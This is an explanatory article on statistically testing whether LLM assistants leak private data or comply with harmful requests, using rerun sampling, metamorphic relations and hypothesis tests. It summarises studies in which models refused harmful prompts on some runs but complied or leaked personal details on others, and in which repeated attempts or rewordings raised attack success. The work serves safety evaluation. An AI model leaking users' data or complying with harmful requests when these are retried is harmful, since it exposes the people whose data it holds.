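# Testing the safety of language models whose answers vary: metamorphic relations, rerun diagnosis and statistical bounds

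## Why ordinary pass-or-fail tests do not fit a language model

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text and, increasingly, takes actions such as querying a database or sending an email. Safety testers give the model prompts and check whether its output breaks a stated rule. Most of their methods come from software engineering, where a test runs a program on a fixed input and passes if the output matches the expected one. This works when testers know the right output and the program produces the same output every time, but often neither is true for a language model.

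Suppose a customer-service assistant for an online shop can read the order database but must not reveal one customer's personal data to another. Any answer or action that does so is a violation. A tester who asks the same model for the phone number on a neighbour's order, using the same words each time, may get a refusal on Monday and the number on Tuesday.

### How a model picks its words

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt and the text written so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much the scores matter. A token i with score zᵢ gets the probability

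exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the reply about the neighbour's order could plausibly begin with only two tokens, "Sorry" and "The", and "Sorry" scores two points higher. The reply then begins with "Sorry" 88% of the time at temperature 1, 98% at 0.5 and 73% at 2. At temperature zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, but *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that answers can still vary because of the hardware and the way the software runs on it.

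The first token matters because every later one depends on it. After "Sorry" a disclosure is unlikely. After "The" the model may continue with "number is", or with "order details are private". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Adding up those products over every answer that would be a violation gives the violation rate for that prompt:

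p(x) = Σ P(y | x), summed over all violating answers y to the prompt x.

There are far too many possible answers to compute this sum, so testers estimate it by sampling answers and counting violations. Each answer included in the estimate is a trial. For a population of prompts, the violation rate is the average of p(x), weighted by how often each prompt comes up. "The assistant does not reveal personal data" then becomes a claim about the violation rate for one model version, one sampling setting and one stated distribution of prompts.

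### What a single pass is worth

A prompt with a 20% violation rate passes a single run 80% of the time. If the runs are independent, a prompt with violation rate p passes N runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^N, so this prompt passes all of five runs 33% of the time and all of ten runs 11% of the time. A failure is more informative than a pass, because one leaked phone number disproves the claim that the assistant never leaks, while no number of refusals can prove it.

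A language model can refuse a harmful prompt on one run and comply with it on another. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for between 18% and 28% of prompts. When only the seed changed, Llama 3.1 8B's label changed on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones.

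Answers varied much more on some topics than on others. For 89% of the 112 requests that touched on copyright, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm fell below that level. Running each prompt once would have given a representative result for most prompts, but a single run does not show which ones. Larsen tested small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so these percentages may not hold for the strongest current systems.

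An average over prompts can hide whether a few prompts always fail or many fail occasionally. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, drew 100 answers per prompt at each temperature and found failure rates of about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. The 5.5% rate does not by itself show randomness, because it could come from one prompt in eighteen failing every time or from every prompt failing occasionally. An engineer would repair those two systems quite differently.

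A follow-up, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark of risky requests, through Qwen 2.5 7B 5 times each, then 150 times each in a separate test. The share of unsafe answers barely moved, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe answers in the first test, 790 produced at least one in the second. Some of these may be labelling errors, since the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a checked sample. Still, the pattern is expected from the formula above, which gives a prompt with a 2% violation rate a 90% chance of producing no unsafe answers in 5 runs but only a 5% chance in 150.

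### Flaky tests

Long before language models, software engineers used the term "flaky test" for a test that can both pass and fail without any change to the code. *A Survey of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2022) reports this as the usual definition and gives an example from a machine-learning project, where a test required an operation to finish in under one second. The test failed on a slow machine even though nothing was wrong with the program, and the developers eventually deleted it. In a survey of developers that the paper cites, 59% dealt with flaky tests at least monthly.

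*On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) expresses the definition as a formula. A test runs n times on the same code, scoring 1 for each pass and 0 for each fail. It is flaky if the total is more than 0 but less than n. If the shop's assistant refuses in 17 of 20 runs and leaks in 3, the total is 17, so the test is flaky.

Whether a test counts as flaky depends on how many times it is run. A prompt with a 1% violation rate gives 20 clean runs out of 20 about 82% of the time, in which case the test counts as stable under the formula. In ordinary software, a flaky test is usually a nuisance to repair or remove, but removing one for a language model that samples its answers could discard the prompts on which the model sometimes leaks.

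A verdict can also vary because something in the program or its surroundings has changed between runs. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) calls this statefulness, where outcomes depend on each other or their probability distribution shifts, and uses "non-determinism" only for outcomes that are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. For example, a calculator that still holds "1+1" when the tester types "1+1" again will compute "1+11+1". An assistant that keeps notes from earlier conversations has the same problem, and the formula (1 − p)^N does not apply to it unless the tester restores the same starting state before each run.

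### Hypotheses and bounds, with a bent coin

A bent coin can stand in for the assistant, with tails representing a violation. The shop will accept the coin only if it lands tails less than 20% of the time. The tester starts with a null hypothesis, the statement they will try to reject. In certification, the null hypothesis is that the coin is unacceptable because it lands tails 20% of the time or more.

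The tester decides to flip the coin 14 times and pass it if every flip comes up heads. A coin that lands tails exactly 20% of the time passes with probability 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, and a coin that lands tails more often is less likely to pass. Passing either coin is a false certification. The significance level is the highest probability of false certification the tester will accept, fixed in advance and commonly 5%. Thirteen flips would be too few at that level, because 0.8¹³ is 5.5%.

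A safe coin can also fail this test. A coin that lands tails 1% of the time passes 87% of the time, but one that lands tails 5% of the time, also well inside the limit, passes only 49% of the time. These percentages are the test's power, which here means the probability that it passes a safe coin. In a comparison of two coins, power means the probability of detecting a real difference between them.

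After 14 heads, the tester can also work out how high the rate of tails, p, might still be. Solving (1 − p)¹⁴ = 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 19.3%. The 95% means that if many testers repeated the experiment, at least 95% of their bounds would be at or above the true rate. It is not the probability that this particular coin's rate of tails is below 19.3%. After a single head, the same calculation gives a bound of 95%, so one pass excludes only coins that land tails almost every time.

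The choice of null hypothesis matters. If the tester had assumed the coin was safe and looked for evidence against it, they would not have rejected that assumption after one head. They would also have judged more coins safe with fewer flips.

### The oracle problem

Testing an assistant requires some way to decide whether an answer is a violation, which software engineers call an oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to William Howden in 1978 and define the oracle problem as the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Elaine Weyuker gave the classic account in 1982, in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. People write some programs precisely because they do not know the answer.

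Language models make the problem worse in a different way, because many answers to one prompt can be acceptable, as Zheng and colleagues note, and the requirements are often as loose as "helpful" or "harmless". A tester therefore cannot write down a single expected reply to an angry customer, for example.

A safety rule is narrower than general correctness, and a tester can sometimes write a specified oracle for it, meaning an explicit rule that decides whether an answer passes. For the shop, the tester could plant an invented customer in the database and search every answer for that customer's phone number. This check takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it misses a number written out in words. A judge, meaning a model or classifier that reads the answer and decides whether it passes, can catch that but makes other mistakes. *The Oracle Problem and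 the Teaching of Software Testing* sorts these mistakes into misses and false alarms.

The remaining option is to compare answers with each other. If the assistant refuses to give out the neighbour's number, it should also refuse when the customer asks again more politely. This check does not need a reference answer, but it does need a way to tell a refusal from a disclosure, so it often still uses a judge or a text search.

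### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing is based on comparing outputs in this way. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) introduces it with a program that computes sines. Few people can tell whether −0.5366 is the right value for sin(12), with the angle in radians. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and check whether the results agree. A program that mistakenly treats its input as degrees returns about 0.208 for the first and −0.154 for the second, so the tester finds the fault without knowing either correct value.

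The equation is a metamorphic relation, which states how outputs should be related when the tester changes one input into another in a known way. The original input is the source test case and the changed one is the follow-up test case. For a language model, these are the source prompt and the follow-up prompt. The relation need not be an equality. For example, adding a word to a web search should not increase the number of results. Segura and colleagues show a search for "metamorphic" that returned about 4.2 million results, while "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380.

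A relation is only a partial oracle, because every correct program satisfies it but some wrong ones do too. A program that mistakenly returned −sin(x), or always returned zero, would still satisfy sin(x) = sin(π − x). Similarly, the shop's assistant could give the neighbour's number to both the blunt customer and the polite one. The relation would hold even though both answers would be violations.

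The method dates from *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), although Segura and colleagues point to earlier uses of mathematical identities to check numerical programs. Chen and his colleagues started from the complaint that testers wasted passed tests, usually learning nothing further from them. In one example, a program looks up a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Given 25, it correctly returns position 6. The tester uses that result to choose the next inputs, the neighbouring numbers 18 and 40. The program finds neither, because a coding error makes it skip an element each time it moves to the upper half, so the first test had passed by luck.

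Their report already noted that the method works without an oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, and this became its main attraction. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers used one simple relation to find over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers.

### Combining the three methods

A program that computes sines gives the same answer each time it runs on the same input, but a chatbot may not. Barr and colleagues warn that equality between outputs is usually too crude a relation when the outputs vary from run to run. Suppose the polite and the blunt request each have a violation rate of 20%, so the wording makes no difference. If a tester collects one answer to each, one will be a refusal and the other a leak 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). A tester who reported every such disagreement as a fault in how the assistant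 handles politeness would be wrong each time.

*A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) lists metamorphic testing and statistical hypothesis testing among five families of techniques for systems without a usable oracle. A language model needs both, along with the reruns that engineers use to diagnose flaky tests. Metamorphic relations provide a partial oracle when nobody can write down the right answer. Rerunning under controlled conditions helps the tester tell whether a difference came from the wording, chance, memory left over from an earlier conversation or a judge that changed its verdict. Statistics limit what the tester may conclude from the counts, but as Böhme observes, a statistical guarantee covers only the kinds of failure that the checking procedure can recognise. If the shop's text search misses phone numbers written out in words, a thousand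 clean runs provide no evidence about whether the answers contain them.

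## Turning a safety claim into something a test can refute

The online shop's assistant can read the order database, send emails and add notes to orders. Before launch, the manager wants to be able to say that "the assistant does not leak customer data". Two people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether this is true, because the claim doesn't specify what counts as a leak, who is asking, which version of the assistant it covers or whether one leak in a million conversations would make it false.

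To make a safety claim refutable, the tester fixes six things before seeing any results: the event to count, the distribution of prompts, the system and its settings, the trial, the tolerated violation rate and the risk of error. Not every claim can be tested this way. Researchers who examined the safety claims in two system cards, the reports developers publish with new models, could test only about half of them by prompting.

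### What counts as a leak

The event a test counts should be the harm itself, but testers often count something that only tends to accompany it. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for AI agents that work with customer records. Some of its queries ask for other customers' email addresses, phone numbers and orders, much like the question about the neighbour. A judge model classifies each response by whether the agent refused or otherwise showed awareness that the information was confidential. This measures awareness, as intended, but not disclosure. The reply "I can't find that order" discloses nothing, although it is not a refusal, while "I shouldn't share this, but his number ends in 417" shows awareness and still leaks part of the number.

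Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success can greatly overstate how many harmful requests succeed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that collected 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests. Every request got at least one answer with none of the listed refusal phrases, but manual inspection found a successful answer for only about 42% of the requests.

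Whether a disclosure is a violation also depends on who receives it. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025) counts a violation when an assistant reveals a personal detail in a task where it should withhold it. A user's high blood pressure belongs in a message to a doctor but not in one to a financial adviser. Likewise, the shop's assistant may read a phone number back to the customer who owns it.

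A safety test should also count attempted violations. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, gave 19 current models business tasks in a simulated company. Their software blocked every message and every change to a record, so they counted an attempt to send sensitive data as a disclosure. Otherwise every model would have looked safe. Models tried to send sensitive data to the wrong audience in 249 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer. The researchers reported the other 33 runs separately. Counting crashes as clean runs would lower a model's violation rate, especially if it crashed often.

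For the shop, then, a violation is any answer, email or note, sent or attempted, that gives a customer all or part of another customer's phone number, email address, postal address or order, whether in digits or in words. A precise definition of unsafe behaviour can still be a terrible one. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'".

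### Harm that no later sentence repairs

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes a safety property as one that holds when some "bad thing" does not happen while a program runs. If the bad thing does happen, it happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can undo it. More formally, P is a safety property if every run that breaks P has a first part, σ₁…σᵢ, such that any continuation of that part also breaks P.

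Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to text in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They define a set of bad outputs, Λ, such that if an output is in Λ, so is every longer output that begins with it. For example, if "Your neighbour's number is 01632 960417" is in Λ, so is that sentence followed by an apology. A tester can therefore stop the run once the model leaks the number, because the rest of the answer cannot change the verdict.

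Harmful text does not always follow this rule, although Nazeri and colleagues assume it does. Suppose an answer begins "The parcel went to 14 Mill Lane" and continues "which is the address on your own account". A judge that read only the first part could report a leak, although the full answer contains none. When later words can change the verdict, the tester has to judge the complete answer. An email that sends an address to the wrong customer can be judged immediately, because no later message can make the recipient forget the address.

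"The answer contains a refusal" is a liveness property rather than a safety property. Alpern and Schneider use the term for a requirement that something good eventually happens, which no beginning can rule out. An answer that has not refused yet may do so in its next sentence. They prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Answer the customer's question without revealing anyone else's data" has both parts, and an assistant that refuses everything satisfies only the safety part. A low violation rate should therefore be reported with a measure of usefulness. In the tests by Sadon and colleagues, Nova Pro and GPT-6 Astra were both among the four models with the fewest violations, but GPT-6 Astra did its task correctly in 88 of 123 runs and Nova Pro in only 30.

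Some leaks do not show in any single answer. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that patterns across a model's harmless-looking answers can carry information about a secret in its prompt. A judge that only searches the text for the secret will miss these leaks. The claim that answers do not depend on the secret at all is a hyperproperty, a claim about how different runs compare, so testers cannot check it by inspecting one run at a time.

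### The prompts, the system and the trial

A violation rate depends on which conversations are counted. If users ask for somebody else's data in one conversation in 10,000, and the assistant leaks it in 1% of those conversations and in no others, its violation rate is 1% for such requests and one in a million for all conversations. The shop's tester chooses the narrower group, collects such requests from old chat logs, replaces the real people with invented customers and draws prompts from this pool at random.

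The pool should include only prompts where complying would be a violation. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activities. One clearly asked for a violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A high rate of compliance with such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

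The system being tested includes more than the model, so the tester records the model identifier, the assistant's instructions, the temperature, the available tools and the contents of the database. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, warns that a hosted model can change while its name stays the same, so the tester also records the date. Messages from the test environment may also affect the results. In most tasks, Sadon and colleagues used software that informed the model that the environment was read-only. In a few, they had the software report that the change had succeeded, to check whether models behaved the same without the warning.

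For the shop, a trial is one prompt drawn from the pool and sent in a new conversation, plus the assistant's one reply, including any actions it attempts. If customers could keep pressing the assistant for ten turns, the tester might count the whole conversation as the trial, and the violation rate would probably be higher.

The tolerated leak rate depends on how much harm a leak does, so statistics cannot set it. Suppose the shop chooses 0.1%, or one trial in 1,000, and accepts a 5% risk of passing an assistant that leaks at that rate or higher. The manager's claim then becomes: "For this version and these settings, the probability that the assistant leaks in reply to a request drawn from this pool is below 0.1%."

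### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

That claim is about an average over prompts, and two other quantities often have similar names. As before, p(x) is the violation rate of prompt x, and here x is drawn from the pool.

- Mean violation rate: μ = E[p(x)]
- Share of prompts whose own rate exceeds a limit τ: S(τ) = P[p(x) > τ]
- Chance of at least one violation in k independent attempts at a prompt with rate p: 1 − (1 − p)^k

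The shop can use the mean to estimate how many leaks to expect, and the share of prompts above a limit to estimate how many prompts a malicious customer could rely on. The chance of at least one violation matters when someone can keep trying.

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 prompts. In one version of the assistant, one prompt always causes a leak and the other 999 never do. In another, each prompt causes a leak one time in 1,000.

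| | One prompt always fails | Every prompt fails 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean violation rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of prompts with a rate above 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Chance of a leak in 1,000 attempts at one randomly chosen prompt | 0.1% | 63% |
| Chance of a leak in 1,000 attempts, each with a newly drawn prompt | 63% | 63% |

If the tester runs each prompt once, both versions produce one leak on average, but the first always produces exactly one, while the second has a 37% chance of producing none. If the tester runs each prompt 1,000 times, both produce 1,000 leaks on average, all from one prompt in the first version and from about 632 prompts in the second.

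The last two rows of the table differ because one repeats a single prompt and the other draws a new prompt each time. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes the same distinction. With a new prompt each time, the chance of at least one violation in k tries is 1 − (1 − μ)^k. With one randomly chosen prompt repeated k times, it is E[1 − (1 − p(x))^k], which is never higher and can be far lower when p(x) varies between prompts. For a list of n specific prompts, each tried once, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give the chance as 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂))…(1 − p(xₙ)) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

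Real models fall between the two versions. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that GPT-5 wrongly revealed 9.6% of users' sensitive details at least once when they ran each of 40 tasks once, and 25.1% when they ran each task five times. If every detail had carried the same 9.6% risk each time, five runs would have exposed 39.6%, so some details must be much more prone to leaking than others.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each once at temperature zero, and to 74% at least once when it answered each 10,000 times at temperature 1. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 1.6% to 64%. Some of the rise may come from the change in temperature, and some from errors by the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged an average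 of one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the prompts that a model always answered safely.

An expected count also differs from a probability. A million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one harmful answer that day is about 63%, though a footnote in the same paper gives it as about 1.

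Confusing these quantities can invalidate a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method of attacking a model and 31% for a rival method. The study counted its own method as successful on a request if the attack worked in any of 392 answers, but allowed the rival only one answer. A prompt that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

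A tester cannot calculate the mean success rate per attempt from such a figure without knowing how the rate varies between requests. If 42% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts, the mean could be anywhere from 0.54%, if every request is equally likely to succeed, to 42%, if some requests always succeed and the rest never do.

### Why "never" is the wrong claim to certify

"The assistant never leaks" means that the probability of a leak, p(x), is 0 for every prompt x. One confirmed leak refutes this, however the tester found the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, often serves as such an "existence proof". A red team doesn't need to sample prompts at random to refute the claim, but without random sampling its count of successes does not estimate a violation rate.

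Clean runs cannot prove the claim, because an assistant that leaks data can still produce them by luck. For a model that samples its answers, "never" is also usually false. The temperature formula gives every token some probability, and Nazeri and colleagues observe that the probability of harm is rarely exactly zero. For one request about explosives, they proved that Microsoft's Phi-4 had at least a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of giving a harmful answer, even when it could choose only among the ten most likely tokens at each step. A risk that small would hardly matter to a shop. A shop that does need "never" should stop the assistant from opening other customers' records, so that the assistant could reveal a number only by guessing.

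A claim that sets a limit on the leak rate is harder to refute, because a single leak is compatible with it. If the limit is 0.1% and the true rate is exactly that, 1,000 independent trials will produce at least one leak 63% of the time but four or more only 1.9% of the time, so four leaks would be good evidence that the rate is above the limit.

### Who has to make the case

The shop's null hypothesis, like the one for the bent coin, is that the assistant is not safe enough. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, write it this way, with R for the true failure rate and α for the tolerated one:

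H₀: R ≥ α, against H₁: R < α.

With H₀ in this direction, certifying an unsafe model is a Type I error, and holding back a safe one is a Type II error. The significance level caps only the probability of a Type I error, whatever the sample size, so the shop's 5% cap applies to the mistake that would expose its customers to an unsafe model.

This choice of H₀ also prevents an assistant from passing by default because the test was small, as the coin would have passed after a single head under the opposite null hypothesis. Suppose the tester runs 50 trials and sees no leaks. An assistant that leaks 2% of the time, twenty times the limit, produces this result 36% of the time and would then pass under the opposite null hypothesis. Under Feng and colleagues' H₀, the same result isn't enough to certify the assistant, because one exactly at the 0.1% limit would produce it 95% of the time. Certifying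 an assistant at this limit takes about 3,000 trials without a leak.

Failing to certify the assistant does not show that it is unsafe. To show that, a regulator would test the opposite null hypothesis, that the leak rate is at or below the limit, and would need about four leaks in 1,000 trials to reject it. Fifty trials without a leak, or one leak in 1,000 trials, would support neither conclusion.

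## Choosing metamorphic relations and checking the failures they report

The shop's tester has a pool of requests for other customers' data, but real customers will word such requests in ways the pool does not contain. Metamorphic relations let the tester make new prompts from the old ones. A failure counts against the assistant only if the new prompt still asks for what the tester intended. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, used software to reword harmful requests and found 312 cases in which a model seemed to refuse the original but comply with the new version. They read these cases and confirmed only 19.

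### An if-then rule

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication from an input relation, Rᵢ, to an output relation, Rₒ:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2.

Here f is the system under test and x₁ to xₙ are its inputs. For the shop, Rᵢ might be "x₂ is a politer request for the same thing as x₁", and Rₒ might be "the assistant refuses both or answers both". The test fails if Rᵢ is true and Rₒ is false. If Rᵢ is false because the politer version is a request for something else, the two answers are not a valid test of the assistant.

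A mathematical relation can be exact, such as x² = (−x)² for the square function. A program can compute −x exactly, so a failure always means a fault. The relation "a paraphrase should get the same answer" is closer to a guideline, because two programs will paraphrase the same prompt differently and some of their paraphrases will be bad.

Both prompts must run with the same assistant instructions, logged-in customer account and database contents, unless the relation changes any of these on purpose.

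### Invariance, direction and contrast

Let c(x) and c(x′) be the probabilities that the assistant complies with the source prompt x and the follow-up prompt x′. If complying with x would be a violation, c(x) is the violation rate p(x).

In an invariance relation, the follow-up prompt x′ differs from the source prompt x in a way that should not matter, so c(x′) should equal c(x). The source might be "What is the phone number on my neighbour's order?" and the follow-up the same question in Spanish, in politer wording or with another customer's name in place of the neighbour's. If the assistant refuses one and answers the other, something is wrong, unless the difference is due to random sampling of its answers.

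In a direction relation, the tester changes the prompt in a way that should move compliance in only one direction. Adding a harmful purpose must not make the assistant more likely to help, so c(x′) ≤ c(x). The shop's source prompt could be "When will my neighbour's parcel arrive?", and the follow-up could add "I want to get to it before she does." This relation suits borderline requests because the tester doesn't need to know how often the assistant should help.

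A contrast relation removes the harmful part, which should end the refusal, so c(x′) should be much higher than c(x). If the customer asks for the phone number on their own order instead of the neighbour's, the assistant should give it.

Each of these relations misses some faults. The table shows the result, leaving chance aside, for four faulty versions of the assistant.

| Faulty assistant | Invariance: reword the request | Direction: add a harmful purpose | Contrast: ask about one's own order |
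|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every request | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Reveals every number | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Refuses only requests containing the word "neighbour" | Fails if the new wording drops the word | Passes | Passes |
| Accepts any customer's claim to own an order | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The last assistant passes all three tests and still leaks, because a customer can get the neighbour's number by claiming the neighbour's order as their own. To catch this, the tester can send the same request from different accounts. The assistant should answer "What is the phone number on my order, 5512?" when the owner of order 5512 sends it and refuse when anyone else does. This is also a contrast relation, and an assistant that relies only on the wording of the request will fail it.

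Another weakness of a direction relation is that it compares two rates without limiting either, so an assistant that leaks 60% of the time with or without the harmful purpose passes. If the assistant always answers the source prompt, the relation cannot fail, because the compliance rate is already 100%.

### Wrong in the same way on both prompts

The main weakness of invariance relations is that a model can make the same mistake twice. Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens using datasets with known answers. They sorted their tests by whether the relation held and whether the answer to the source prompt was correct.

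| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | about 53% | about 27% |
| Relation failed | about 11% | about 10% |

The source answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests. In about 27% of the tests it was wrong but the metamorphic relation still held, so the relation missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers. The 27% is an average over very different tasks. It was 13% for judging the sentiment of a text but 57% for naming how two people or things are related. The naming task often has several correct answers, and the researchers compared each answer with only one, so some of the "wrong" answers were probably right.

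In the 11%, the source answer was correct, but the model usually answered the changed prompt wrongly. Checking only the source answer against the known answer would have missed these errors. In *LLMORPH*, the paper on their testing tool, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) give an example in which they told GPT-4o that a glacier forms in an area called a cirque, then asked which features glaciers form. The model correctly answered "unknown". After the tool added extra spaces to the prompt, the model answered "cirque".

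The shop's tester can reduce the main weakness by searching both answers for the planted customer's phone number. A leak in both then counts as two violations, even though the invariance relation holds. The relation is still useful because it adds prompts that weren't in the pool.

### How many reported failures are real

Cho and colleagues reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 distinct relations for language tasks from 44 of them. Most require the two outputs to be equivalent, and the next most common type requires them to differ. The collection includes 11 for content moderation and 10 for detecting toxic text. The researchers implemented 36 of the 191 and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, which newer models have since surpassed. The tests covered question answering, logical inference, sentiment and relations between entities, but not refusals.

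The relations failed in 18% of tests overall, with rates for individual relations ranging from almost zero to 80%. The researchers read 967 of these failures (the paper's introduction gives 937) and judged 62% to be genuine faults. They picked three failures for each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that failed thousands of times counted no more than one that failed a few times. The 62% therefore does not estimate the share of all reported failures that were real. Cho and colleagues report in *LLMORPH* that false alarms made up 0% to 70% of the checked failures, depending on the relation and the task.

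False alarms most often came from transformations that changed the prompt too much or too little. One relation added spelling mistakes and expected the answer to stay the same, but it turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. If a model fails because it can't tell what the misspelled question means, that isn't a fault worth repairing.

Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The software scored how similar two answers were in meaning and treated them as equivalent if the score was above 0.8. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the software treated two ways of saying that the answer was unknown as different. The shop would have the same problem with "I can't share that" and "That information is private". It should therefore compare what the assistant disclosed in each answer rather than score how similar the answers are.

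Rerunning a failed test does not show whether the transformation was sound. The researchers reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and 28% failed in all ten runs. Among the failures they had read, 46% of those caused by bad transformations failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the genuine faults. A garbled prompt stays garbled on every run, so the failures that repeat most reliably may be the least useful for finding genuine faults.

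For each relation, their tool has a function that changes the input, a function that compares the outputs and an optional set of conditions that both prompts and answers must meet. If a pair breaks a condition, the tool marks the pair as invalid. For the shop, a useful condition is that the follow-up prompt contains the same order number.

### Changing the person or the language

Fairness tests rely heavily on invariance relations, in which the tester usually changes a detail about a person. *Meta-Fair* (Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues, 2025) used 14 relations covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, wealth and appearance. In one, the tester asks for business advice for Khadija and then for Teresa. In another, the tester asks for the top three skills of a TV presenter and then of a female TV presenter. If only the second list includes "appearance and grooming", the answer has changed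 for a reason that should not matter.

Two free-form answers can differ widely without either being biased, so the researchers designed several relations to leave less room for variation. In some, the model gives a ranked list or a score. For example, it rates how reliable a homeless person and a landlord are as sources of information, from 1 to 5, and the test fails only if the scores differ by at least 3. In others, the follow-up prompt includes the model's first answer. For example, the model lists the qualities of a good bisexual software developer, then answers "yes" or "no" to whether that list suits a software developer in general. Here the second input depends on the first output, which the formula with Rᵢ and Rₒ does not allow, so Zheng and colleagues define a relation more broadly, as a condition on all the inputs and outputs together.

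Romero-Arjona and colleagues generated about 7,900 tests and evaluated 11 models. The tests flagged 29% of roughly 36,800 runs as biased, and in a set of 670 labelled cases, people agreed with 92% of the flags on average. These relations also miss mistakes that a model makes in both answers. One test pairs the question of whether a person with red hair is more likely to be a successful entrepreneur with the same question about black hair. A model passes if it answers "yes" to both, although neither answer makes sense.

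Whether an identity should matter depends on the request. One relation compares team-building ideas for a company with ideas for a Muslim-owned company. A suggestion to avoid events with alcohol might be a stereotype or a sensible courtesy, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the test has failed. The shop's case is simpler, because no customer's religion or name affects their right to privacy. The tester must still make sure the software never swaps in the name of the customer who is asking.

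Changing a prompt's language raises different problems. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had native speakers translate 500 English prompts into 12 South Asian languages, then ran all 6,000 translations on ten models. GPT-4o judged each answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. All 12 translations of a prompt got the same label only 12.8% of the time.

This figure may overstate the problem, because a single different label out of 12 counts as disagreement. If each translation independently got its prompt's usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would agree about 12% of the time. Some of the differences also had nothing to do with language, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.3 and the judge made mistakes. The judge's agreement with people had a kappa of about 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A change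 from "safe" to "refusal" also counted as disagreement, although neither label means a harmful answer. For a privacy claim, the shop's tester should count leaks in each language rather than the share of prompts on which all languages agree.

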